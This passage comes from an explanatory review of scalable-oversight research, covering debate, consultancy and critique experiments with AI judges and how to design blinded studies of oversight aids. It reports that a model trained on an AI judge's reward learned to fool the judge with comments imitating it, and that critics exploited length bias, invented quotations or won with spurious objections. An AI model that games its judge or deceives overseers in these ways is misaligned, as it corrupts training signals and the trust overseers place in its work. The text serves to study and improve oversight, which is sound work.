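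The results for single advisers suggest as much. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 had to defend the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Human advisers defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. To reduce the problem, the researchers used tempting wrong answers and adjusted the instructions.

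A concession practically gives the judge the answer. A model that had reached a wrong answer through faulty reasoning, or had learned to deceive, would have no reason to concede. Judges in deployment could therefore miss errors that they would have caught in an experiment where models told to defend a wrong answer may concede.

### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Michael and colleagues had their adviser give the wrong answer half the time to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model learns to sound right whether or not it is. The even split also gave judges the same starting odds as in debate. But it means the adviser's choice gives the judge no information about which answer is correct, and a judge who always accepts it scores 50%.

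As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, consultancy has the same structure as an ordinary review of one model's answer. But few people would tolerate an assistant that was wrong half the time, as the consultant is. In deployment the error rate will usually be lower, and nobody can promise the user that it is exactly half.

This can change which method looks better. With human advisers, judges were right about 60% of the time when the adviser defended the wrong answer. Their overall accuracy of 74% then implies about 88% when the adviser defended the right one. If judges reacted in the same way to an adviser who is right with probability *q*, their accuracy would be

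0.88*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*).

At *q* = 0.5 this gives 74%, ten points below debate. At *q* = 0.9 it gives about 85%, slightly above the 84% for debate, while accepting every answer would give 90%. This is only an illustration, because judges would probably behave differently with a more reliable adviser, but it shows that debate's advantage over consultancy depends partly on an error rate that the researchers chose.

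### Differences in ability instead of hidden text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) changed two of these features. It covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. Some tasks hid an article from the judge, but in others, on subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so any advantage had to come from the debaters' greater ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strengths judged. The researchers compared debate with consultancy and with direct answering, in which the judge model answered the question itself.

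Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the adviser's side was random. Direct answering was harder to beat. On tasks with a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all the judges did best when they could read the article for themselves. On text tasks with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than on its own.
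- GPT-3.5 did better with debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, did worse with debate.

The researchers consider the two middle cases the most relevant to oversight, since those judges were weaker than the debaters but not hopelessly weak. In these cases, debate helped a little or not at all. Much of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments may therefore have come from debaters supplying missing facts, and less of it from debaters helping the judge reason. Kenton and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that training had prepared the judge models to answer questions but not to assess debates.

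They also studied advisers who choose their own side. They used existing conversations for this, selecting those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The model's choice was correct for 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

Judges of these consultancies tended to accept the adviser's answer whether it was right or wrong. When the same model faced an opponent in a debate, judges did somewhat worse if its answer was right but much better if it was wrong. Because the model was usually right, consultancy led to higher overall accuracy than debate on the hidden-article tasks. On the other tasks, accuracy was about equal for the strongest judge, while weaker judges did better with consultancy. Debate thus lost its lead in overall accuracy once advisers were no longer wrong half the time.

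### Why accuracy can reward blind trust

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to measure methods like debate. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which an AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be equally accurate. That judge could score higher than a weak judge who listened carefully to a debate, even though OpenTrust provides no oversight.

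In their view, a random adviser does not solve the problem, because debate beating such an adviser shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. An unaided judge is also a poor baseline for accuracy, because that judge has less information.

They propose to measure how much an AI gains by telling the truth. Let *p*<sub>true</sub> be the probability the judge gives to the AI's answer when the AI argues for the true one, and *p*<sub>false</sub> the probability the judge gives to its answer when it argues for the false one. The agent score difference is

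ASD = ln *p*<sub>true</sub> − ln *p*<sub>false</sub>.

Suppose that the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. Then

ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = −0.223 − (−0.511) ≈ 0.29.

The result is positive, so an AI is more likely to be believed if it tells the truth. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. Under OpenTrust both are 1, and the score is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0, which correctly indicates that lying puts the AI at no disadvantage. In a debate between identical models that speak at the same time, both sides appear in a single transcript, so *p*<sub>false</sub> = 1 − *p*<sub>true</sub>. The score then depends only on how strongly the judge favours the truth, and measures much the same thing as accuracy.

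Unlike accuracy, the agent score difference does not depend on how often the AI is truthful. With the probabilities above, a judge who hears the truth half the time gives the true answer an average probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. If the AI is truthful 95% of the time, the average rises to 0.78, even though the judge is no better at resisting lies. The agent score difference is 0.29 in both cases.

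Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small demonstration on 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as debaters and advisers. They replaced the logarithms with squared errors to avoid infinite scores. By their formula, the new score is twice the gap between the two probabilities. The gap averaged 0.68 to 0.71 for different forms of debate, but only 0.14 to 0.18 for consultancy. The judge's own beliefs, before it heard from any AI, gave a gap of 0.62, so most of debate's score was available without a debate, and consultancy made the judge much easier to mislead.

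To use this measure, researchers must know the true answer so that they can tell the AI which side to take, and they must assume that a model that lies on instruction resembles one that lies for its own reasons. If today's models are poor liars, *p*<sub>false</sub> will be too low and the method will look better than it is. The score also treats the AI as trying only to be believed, and an average can hide rare cases in which a lie gains the AI a great deal. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on simulated lying and suggest that future work also look at the worst cases.

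Their argument is strongest when debate is a way to train AI systems, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Someone who uses debate to decide whether to accept an answer today still needs to know how often the decision will be right. For that purpose, the judge's accuracy is a useful measure if the adviser makes errors at a realistic rate and the researchers compare the judge with the deference baseline.

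Khan and colleagues had already studied incentives by making AI debaters more persuasive. The debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, and judges became more accurate. Judges became less accurate when a single adviser was made more persuasive. Stronger debaters also helped judges in the broader set of tasks that Kenton and colleagues used, but the effect was weaker.

### Human judges without a hidden text

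In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on facts about science and technology. The debaters, both Claude Opus 4.5, had the advantage of knowing more than the judges, who were not experts in the subjects. Neither debater had a secret document or privileged access to the answer.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims, with one true and one false claim in each. One pair was about whether American policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s limited an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Each participant chose a claim, read a debate of three turns per side, and chose again. Participants judged only one debate each, so they could not learn from earlier ones. About half of the participants in each group began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners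 had never existed.

| What participants experienced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, in a group that later discussed it | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, in a group that later discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The last two rows show accuracy before any discussion. Only the 16-point gain in the first row was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Consultancy increased people's confidence but not their accuracy.

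The different starting points exaggerate the contrast between debate and consultancy. The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. If everyone in it had guessed again, accuracy would probably have risen to about 50%, accounting for more than half of the gain. A control group that answered twice without reading anything would have shown how much of the gain came from answering a second time. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, so the final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points and, by itself, is not clearly better than chance.

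The results from the other two debate groups make a real benefit more likely. Both groups started near 50% and also improved, by 11 and 4 points. Participants in another group read a debate and then answered a question about a related claim that the debaters had not discussed. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance.

Carro and colleagues removed the hidden text, but their judges still chose between a true claim and a false one. The researchers also still assigned the debaters sides, and told them to keep to a general position that was consistently true or consistently false. They wrote the claims themselves and did not have specialists verify them, so some of the true and false labels may be wrong.

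Results for AI judges were mixed. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 85.3% to 79.0% was not statistically significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already had most of the facts, so the debaters had little to add. This fits the 2024 experiments, where debate helped most when the judge lacked information.

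### Debate as a source of training rewards

A developer can train a model by rewarding answers that a judge accepts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) presents a form of debate designed for this purpose, without most of the artificial features. One model wrote its own solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle. A critic then decided for itself whether to agree, and a weaker judge, which could see the whole task, labelled the solution correct or incorrect. Neither the model nor the critic was assigned a side, and the proportion of wrong solutions was the model's natural error rate. In the comparison condition, the model defended its solution without a critic.

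The researchers scored the labels with macro-F1, which does not reward blind approval as accuracy does. For each label,

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* counts the solutions that rightly received the label, *FP* those that wrongly received it and *FN* those that should have received it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average for the two labels. If 75% of solutions are correct and the judge approves all of them, accuracy is 75%. F1 is 0.86 for "correct" but zero for "incorrect", so macro-F1 is only 0.43.

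Debate raised macro-F1 by about 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and the other two showed no effect. One of the three gains fell to 7 points under a simpler prompt. In those three pairings, judges approved fewer wrong solutions, so a model trained on their labels would have fewer mistakes to learn from. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second independent adviser did not match debate's results, so extra computation alone does not explain the benefit.

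Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It had begun to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and rebuttals did not measurably improve the labels. The researchers did not train a model on the labels.

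*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. The model received a reward when a weaker, fixed AI judge accepted its answer. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the answer. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, not to set the reward.

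Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that imitated the judge. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
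| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and known answers, since (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45. But comparing peaks overstates how well the judge-only method would do in deployment, because a developer needs known answers to tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Without them, the developer might keep training well into the decline, whereas debate holds its accuracy, so the two-point difference understates debate's advantage.

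The method worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers constrain them. They describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

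When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason before its verdict, the critic often invented quotations from the solution it was attacking, and the judge was easily swayed. A rebuttal from the first model improved the judge's verdicts in this setting, although both sides also resorted to bold type and capital letters. Software could catch the invented quotations by comparing them with the solution, as it does with story quotations in the hidden-text experiments.

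## How should a study keep the answer from its raters and still be scored?

Researchers create most answer leaks while designing a study. The table lists seven criteria in roughly the order a designer encounters them. Some have a published basis, and others are inferences from how earlier studies went wrong.

| Criterion | Sign that a study has broken it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| List what a user will know | The instructions contain a fact that researchers could only get from the answer key | Inference from medical reporting standards |
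| Separate case builders, raters and scorers | One person does two of the jobs, or scorers know who had the aid | Medical standards |
| Use natural errors beside planted ones | The aid does much better on planted errors | Practice in the CriticGPT study |
| Include faultless cases, and cases where every offered answer is wrong | A rater who flags everything, or who works by elimination, scores well | Medical standards for faultless cases; otherwise inference |
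| Give only the feedback that deployment gives | Trust in the aid shifts as raters learn the answers | Inference from experiments on feedback |
| Measure what raters already know | Raters often give the right answer before they see the aid | Practice of Recchia and colleagues |
| Ask raters afterwards what they guessed about the design | Raters who guessed correctly score higher than the rest | Inference |

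### What a user will know

The list of what a user will know should cover the task, the AI's output, the aid, any tools or documents the user can consult, and whatever the user has heard about the AI's reliability. Raters should get everything on the list and nothing else. A code reviewer will normally have the programmer's request, the code, a computer to run it on and the critique, but won't know whether the code has bugs or how many. Researchers should write the list before they build the cases, because afterwards they can easily find a reason to call a convenient hint realistic.

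Amarasinghe and colleagues ask that a realistic study use the real task and its real measure of success, data from the real setting, people who do the job, and comparisons that can isolate what the explanations add. A study can meet all these requirements and still leak information about the answers, for example by telling professional analysts how many of the transactions they review are fraudulent.

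The AI's reliability is the hardest entry to write, because raters will assume something about it even if nobody tells them anything. The safest choice is the sentence a user would read, such as a warning on the product's screen. Jain and colleagues gave raters warnings of this kind, telling them that the assistant's summaries and evidence could be misleading, and that its quotations really came from the web pages but might still be untrustworthy or irrelevant. These warnings did not depend on the answers to the study's questions.

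### Blinding rules from medical testing

*Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* reproduces the two questions about blinding from QUADAS-2, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. The first is whether the people who read the new test did so without knowing the reference diagnosis, and the second is whether the people who established the reference diagnosis did so without knowing the new test's result.

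In a diagnostic study, blinding the people who read the test prevents leaks to raters, and blinding those who establish the diagnosis protects the ground truth. The EQUATOR Network's *Information available to performers or readers of the index test*, a guide to the STARD reporting standard, explains that assessors who have seen the new test's result may let it guide their diagnosis, which makes the test look too accurate. Tests that depend on subjective interpretation are especially vulnerable.

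Suppose an expert reads an oversight aid's comments before deciding whether a program has a bug. If the aid persuades the expert of a bug that does not exist, the answer key will include that bug, and the aid will get credit for finding it. Experts should therefore establish the ground truth before they see the aid's output. If the aid later reports a fault they missed, another expert can check it, but faults reported by unaided raters need the same check. Otherwise, the answer key can be corrected only in the aid's favour.

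Scorers have to know the answer, but they should not know whether a rater had the aid. A rater who has read an AI critique may repeat its phrasing and so reveal that they had the aid, so it helps if scorers see only a short statement of the fault and its location.

STARD asks researchers to report what each group knew, but does not tell them to blind anyone. The EQUATOR Network points out that a clinician who knows a patient's symptoms may read a scan differently, but clinicians may also have that information when they read scans in practice, and readers with too little information may do worse than they would at work. The same reasoning supports listing what users of an oversight aid will know.

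Both standards have newer versions. The University of Bristol recommends QUADAS-3, published in February 2026. Reviewers using it judge the risk of bias for each estimate instead of once for the whole study. This would suit the CriticGPT study, whose counts of bugs caught are more reliable than its overall preferences. Reviewers also describe an ideal trial and compare the study with it.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added 18 new or modified items to STARD. A copy that one research team filled in, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, still has both blinding items. It also has items on who the intended user is and whether the data have the mix of cases expected in the intended population. Another extension, QUADAS-C,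 covers comparisons between tests, including reading with and without assistance. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, it is used to check whether researchers paired or randomised the tests and whether readers interpreted each test without knowing the result of the other.

Other medical rules fit oversight aids less well. One question in QUADAS-2 is whether researchers avoided a case-control design, in which they select people known to be ill and people known to be healthy instead of taking patients as they come. A study that uses programs with and without planted bugs has this design, which may be the only way to get enough known faults. Researchers can use it if they say so and correct for the artificial mix.

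A study should also avoid over-blinding, which means withholding information that users would have. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* reviewed studies in which several people read the same medical images, and found that in 73% of the studies, readers had no clinical information about individual patients.

Medical researchers can also often wait for a biopsy or a follow-up exam to settle a diagnosis. Researchers testing an oversight aid can score only the cases that somebody can settle, which are probably easier than the ones the aid is meant for. Blinding raters to the answer doesn't solve this problem, and questions with no known answer need other methods.

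### Choosing the cases

Natural errors are more like the ones users will meet, but researchers know only about those that someone has already noticed, so a study may need planted errors too. It should report results for the two kinds separately. If the aid is much better at finding planted errors, it may be responding to how people plant them. Researchers can also give a few programmers a mixture of planted and natural bugs and ask them which is which. If the programmers can tell them apart, raters may be able to as well.

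A study needs some cases without faults, because users have to decide when to stop looking. If every program has a bug, a reviewer never has to reject a critique entirely. A designer can check for this problem by calculating what a rater would score by flagging everything or by accepting everything. If either strategy scores well, the designer needs to change the measure or the cases.

Showing that a case has no faults is harder than showing that it has one. In the CriticGPT study, contractors with critiques reported problems in some answers that an earlier rater had called flawless. If a supposedly sound program has a bug that nobody noticed, the study will count a reviewer's discovery of it as a false alarm. Several experts should therefore examine the sound cases at least as carefully as the faulty ones.

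When raters choose between answers, some questions should offer no correct answer, and raters should be able to reject every option, unless the options are a claim and its denial. This prevents the reasoning by elimination that was possible in the debates about stories.

### How the error rate changes the meaning of a flag

Suppose reviewers with an aid flag 70% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones. How much someone should trust a flag depends on what share of the outputs are wrong. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs.

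| Outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 100 | 78% |
| 15% | 105 | 170 | 38% |
| 5% | 35 | 190 | 16% |

If *c* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, *f* is the share of sound outputs that they flag, and *π* is the share of outputs that are wrong, then

share of flags that are correct = *cπ* / (*cπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

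The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. Their flags look dependable in a study where half the outputs are wrong, but at work, where 5% are wrong, about five flags in six are false alarms, and colleagues may soon start to ignore them. Overall accuracy doesn't show this drop in reliability, because it rises from 75% in the first row to 79.5% in the last. Accepting every output in the last row would be 95% accurate, even though it would catch no errors.

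In the fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, professional analysts who saw the model's risk score caught 49.3% of the fraudulent transactions and wrongly flagged 12% of the legitimate ones. At the actual fraud rate of 15%, 42% of their flags were correct. If half the transactions had been fraudulent, as in the earlier study, and the analysts had caught and wrongly flagged the same shares, about 80% of their flags would have been correct.

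A set in which half the outputs are wrong is still acceptable if researchers report *c* and *f* separately and use the formula to calculate the expected results at a realistic error rate. This calculation assumes that raters behave the same way when errors are rare, which may be false. Raters who find nothing in twenty programs may check the next one less carefully. Researchers can reduce the problem by not telling raters the share of wrong outputs and by varying it between raters, which also shows whether *c* and *f* change with it.

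### Feedback, prior knowledge and guesses about the design

Withholding all feedback is right for an aid whose users never learn the answer, but it is unrealistic for jobs where people learn from their mistakes. For such jobs, Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that raters first work with each type of assistance and then get a performance review, with only their decisions after the review counting towards the result. Raters would then know what an experienced user knows about the assistance, without learning the answers to the questions that count.

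Researchers can find out what raters already know by asking for an answer and a confidence rating before showing the aid. When Recchia and colleagues did this with two-choice questions, people were right only 60% of the time where they said they were doing more than guessing, so their confidence was a rough guide to what they knew. Researchers can use these first answers to calculate the deference baseline from the AI's actual errors, instead of assuming that people and the AI tend to get different questions wrong.

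However, asking raters for their own answer first may change the result. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less blindly on AI advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. A study that asks for a first answer to every question may therefore underestimate over-reliance among users who see the advice immediately. One solution is to get the first answers from a separate group of similar people. This shows which questions such people can answer alone, though not what any particular rater knew.

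Researchers should ask raters, after the last judgement but before anyone reveals the answers, what share of the outputs they thought were wrong, whether they recognised any, and whether anything seemed artificial. The replies can raise a suspicion but not confirm it. If raters who correctly guessed that half the programs had bugs also caught more of them, they may have used that knowledge, or they may have guessed correctly because they had found so many bugs. Interviews can bring up things the researchers did not think to ask about, such as the fraud analysts' comments on the lack of feedback.

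### Comparison groups

An aid can change judgements because it takes time to read, may state a verdict, and may present evidence and an argument. Comparing the full aid with no aid measures these effects together, so a study needs other groups to separate them.

| Group | What raters receive | What a comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No aid, ordinary time | The task and the AI's output | The whole effect of the aid, including extra time |
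| No aid, equal extra time | The same, with as much time as raters who have the aid | The aid's effect apart from the time spent |
| Verdict alone | The aid's conclusion, whether right or wrong | What the reasons and evidence add to deference |
| Raw evidence alone | Quotations, search results or test output, with no argument or verdict | What the argument and verdict add or take away |
| Placebo | Something that looks like the aid but has no useful content | The effect of the content |
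| Answer without reasons | The correct answer from the key, which raters know to be correct | How much a leak could raise the score |

Amarasinghe and colleagues give an example of a study that lacked the verdict-alone group. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues had five anaesthetists predict whether patients would run short of oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with a model's prediction and an explanation than with neither. Since none of them saw the prediction by itself, the study could not show whether the explanation helped.

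A placebo has to be believable. The fraud analysts rated their information as much poorer when they saw random or irrelevant explanations than when they saw none, although they had the same transaction data and risk score. They had probably realised the explanations were useless. A placebo that people see through can still show whether extra reading slows them down, but not how much of an aid's benefit comes from reassurance. For code review, plausible comments that would fit almost any program may work better than obvious nonsense.

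A study can deliberately leak the answer by giving it to some raters without reasons. If those raters score barely higher than unaided raters, an accidental leak is unlikely to explain a large benefit elsewhere in the study. In studies where raters predict a model's output, the classes-as-concepts control that Poché and colleagues recommend serves a similar purpose.

A study should randomly assign raters to groups and have the groups work at the same time. In their main comparison of ten groups, Jain and colleagues gave each group its own raters and spread people from the previous round evenly among the groups. They also collected new unaided ratings instead of reusing the old ones, because performance might vary with the time of day or week and people might have improved with practice. Unaided raters did improve over the rounds, so reusing old ratings could have made the assistant seem more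 helpful than it was.

### Separating the cases where the aid was wrong

A study should report every comparison separately for cases where the aid was right and cases where it was wrong, because a gain in one group can hide a loss in the other. In the cases where the aid was wrong, comparing aided raters with unaided raters on the same cases reveals any over-reliance.

Researchers first have to decide what counts as a correct aid. Jain and colleagues divided the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was correct, but they note that the evidence behind a wrong verdict may still have been valid and useful. This may be why raters who saw only search results and evidence did no worse when the AI was wrong. Similarly, a critique can point to the right line of code but misdescribe the bug. Scoring the verdict and the supporting claims separately would show which of them misled people.

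A good aid may make too few errors to study. Jain and colleagues raised the share of errors by choosing sentences on which the AI had low confidence, but this left out the errors it made with high confidence. Judging from the accuracy figures, the AI made about 236 errors on all 1,918 sentences and about 111 on the 280 low-confidence ones, so more than half of its errors were outside the main comparison. Confident errors may be the most persuasive, so a study of over-reliance should include some.

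### A critique study redesigned

In the main CriticGPT evaluation, raters who already knew each bug compared critiques of the code. A redesigned study could test whether critiques help reviewers find bugs they do not already know about, and whether critiques help more than the critic's verdict alone. The numbers in this design are illustrative, and a small pilot would provide better ones.

1. The researchers list what reviewers will have, which is the programmer's request, the code, a computer to run it on, the library documentation, and a warning that the AI reviewer can miss problems and report false ones.
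2. Case builders collect 240 programs. Sixty have a planted bug, and 60 have a natural bug that programmers discovered later through a failed test or a user's report. The other 120 have passed extensive tests, and two experts working independently have found nothing seriously wrong with them. The sound and faulty programs are similar in length and subject.
3. The critic reviews every program once and gives a verdict with its comments. The researchers keep all of its reviews, including those that miss the bug or invent one.
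4. The researchers randomly assign 520 programmers to seven groups. Each programmer reviews 12 programs, of which between two and ten are faulty, with an average of six. Nobody tells them the number.
5. For each program, the reviewer either accepts it or names its most serious fault and the line where it occurs. Reviewers get no feedback.
6. At the end, reviewers say what share of the programs they thought had bugs, whether they recognised any, and what they thought the study was about.
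7. Two scorers compare each fault that a reviewer named with the reference description. They do not know which group the reviewer was in, and a third scorer settles disagreements.

| Group | Reviewers | Minutes per program |
|---|---|---|
| Full critique | 120 | 20 |
| Critic's verdict alone | 120 | 20 |
| No aid, equal extra time | 120 | 20 |
| No aid, ordinary time | 40 | 15 |
| Raw evidence, such as test output | 40 | 20 |
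| Placebo comments | 40 | 20 |
| Correct answer without reasons | 40 | 20 |

The researchers tell the last group truthfully whether each program has a serious bug, but not what the bug is. The two groups without an aid also show how often programmers find each bug by themselves, so the others don't need to give a first answer.

The main measure is the share of faulty programs in which reviewers name the real bug. There are two main comparisons, full critique against verdict alone and full critique against no aid with equal time. Because either could succeed by luck, each has to meet a stricter significance level of 2.5% instead of the usual 5%. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%. The number of judgements they need in each group is

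*n* = (2.24 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 465.

The values 2.24 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 2.5% level and the 80% chance. The formula treats the judgements as independent, but judgements by the same person tend to be similar. With six faulty programs per reviewer and an assumed correlation of 0.1 between their results, the number of judgements must be multiplied by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5, which brings it to about 700. That requires 117 reviewers, so 120 gives a small margin. The calculation does not account for critiques helping much more with some bugs than with others, which would require more programs.

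With groups of 40, the study can detect only large differences, because a comparison between one of them and the full-critique group would have a margin of error of about nine points. If the critic missed the real bug in a quarter of the faulty programs, the comparison with unaided reviewers on those programs would have a margin of about 11 points. Researchers who care most about over-reliance should therefore collect more cases where the critic fails.

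The researchers should also plan to compare how often reviewers flag sound programs. Suppose the full critique raises the catch rate from 50% to 60% and the share of sound programs flagged from 10% to 20%. In the study's balanced set, reviewers would decide correctly whether to accept a program 70% of the time, with or without the critique. At work, if 5% of programs had serious bugs, reviewers with the critique would catch 3 bugs per 100 programs instead of 2.5, but would wrongly flag 19 sound programs instead of 9.5. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs of a missed bug and a false alarm, which the researchers should estimate before they see the results, much as the fraud study assigned costs to wrong decisions.

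Researchers should publish their planned comparisons and their rules for excluding reviewers in advance. Recchia and colleagues did this, and replaced reviewers who averaged under two minutes per question or failed too many comprehension questions. Even so, they had to correct logical errors in their plan, and some of their planned statistical models did not produce usable results. Running the whole analysis on made-up data beforehand would catch many such problems.

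### What the precautions cost

The redesigned study needs about 2,040 hours of programmers' time, or over $120,000 at an assumed $60 an hour, excluding pay for case builders and scorers. Most ways to cut this cost would make the study less realistic or less precise.

Using equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs is the most defensible way to make a study smaller. If 5% of 100 outputs are wrong, raters have only five errors to catch, and a measured catch rate of 70% has a standard error of about 20 points. If half are wrong, the standard error is about 6.5 points. A study with a 5% error rate would need 1,000 outputs to include as many errors, so it usually makes sense to balance the set and then convert the results to the realistic error rate.

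Reference descriptions also save money, because graders who have one agree more often and a study needs fewer graders. The redesign keeps this advantage for the scorers. Raters still have to work without a description, and their judgements will vary more. The study needs larger groups of raters to allow for this extra variation, which can't be removed because it is part of what the study is trying to measure.

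Experts are scarce as well as expensive. The fraud study used all three available analysts, and the studies in the medical imaging review had a median of six readers. With so few people, it is better for each expert to work both with and without the aid, on different cases and in a random order, so that differences between experts largely cancel out. A random order also reduces the practice effects that complicated the fraud study, although experts may carry habits from aided cases into unaided ones.

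Cheaper tests can show which aids deserve an expert study. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes simulated users, which are models trained to make the user's decision from the information a person would see. If a simulated user does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains little that would help with the decision. In the fraud setting, simulated users produced the same negative results as the analysts. A good score is less informative than a poor one, because the simulated user has learned from many cases with correct answers and a person may not be able to use the same information. Chen and Talwalkar therefore recommend simulated users for choosing which aids to test, not for replacing people.

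Non-experts are another inexpensive option. Chen and Talwalkar gave participants a simplified version of the task of matching papers with peer reviewers. Highlights from popular explanation methods made participants more confident but worsened their decisions, while highlighting similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile helped. Such results can help researchers choose an aid, but experts may respond differently, as the more practised raters did in the fact-checking study.

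A study that cannot afford seven groups can drop the four small ones first, since they mainly help explain a benefit once there is one. Even a small study should keep the verdict-alone group if the critic states a verdict, because without that group nobody can tell whether reviewers did more than accept the verdict.

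## How can an aid be tested when nobody has the answer?

Even a perfectly blinded study can only score questions with known answers, but people most want oversight aids for questions nobody can answer. If an aid works better on questions with known answers, the study will overstate its value.

### How the choice of questions can favour an aid

When experts can settle a question, it is usually because decisive evidence exists, such as a document, a failed test or a short proof. The same evidence helps an AI find the right answer and gives a rater something to check. The AI may also have seen similar questions and their answers in training.

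In this made-up example, experts can settle 40% of the questions that users bring to an aid.

| Questions | Accuracy without the aid | Accuracy with the aid | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can settle them (40%) | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Nobody can settle them yet (60%) | 50% | 45% | −5 points |
| All questions | 54% | 57% | 3 points |

A study would find a benefit of 15 points, even though the aid does harm where people need it most. A study could also understate the benefit, because people may need less help with questions that experts find easy to settle. The study cannot show which is the case. The agent score difference, a measure used by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, also requires known answers. They acknowledge that methods that do well in their experiments may work only in subjects where ground truth is available.

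For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and built AI validators to screen proposed answers. They could not measure the validators' accuracy on questions without known answers, so they measured it on 500 difficult exam questions with an answer key. They then checked that the results carried over to 30 Stack Exchange questions chosen by the same criteria as the original 500. Those 30 questions had accepted answers, so even this check did not test the validators' accuracy on unanswered questions.

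### Waiting for the answer

Researchers can collect judgements now and score them once the answers are known. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as the dollar's value in roubles at the end of the following month. The answers could not leak because nobody knew them yet, including the researchers, who scored the forecasts more than five weeks later.

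Some participants had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo that was told to follow good forecasting practice. Others had the same model, told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The average error was 0.68 with the good assistant, 0.64 with the bad one and 0.89 in the control group, measured in standard deviations of the control group. The bad assistant seemed to help as much as the good one, although its own forecasts were further from the truth on all six questions.

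One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, largely produced this result. Without that question, the errors were 0.40, 0.47 and 0.67, and the good assistant was significantly better than the bad one. Recruiting more people would not have solved the problem, because they would have forecast the same six events. The study tested help with forecasting, not oversight, but researchers could use the same design to test whether critiques help people judge an AI's forecasts.

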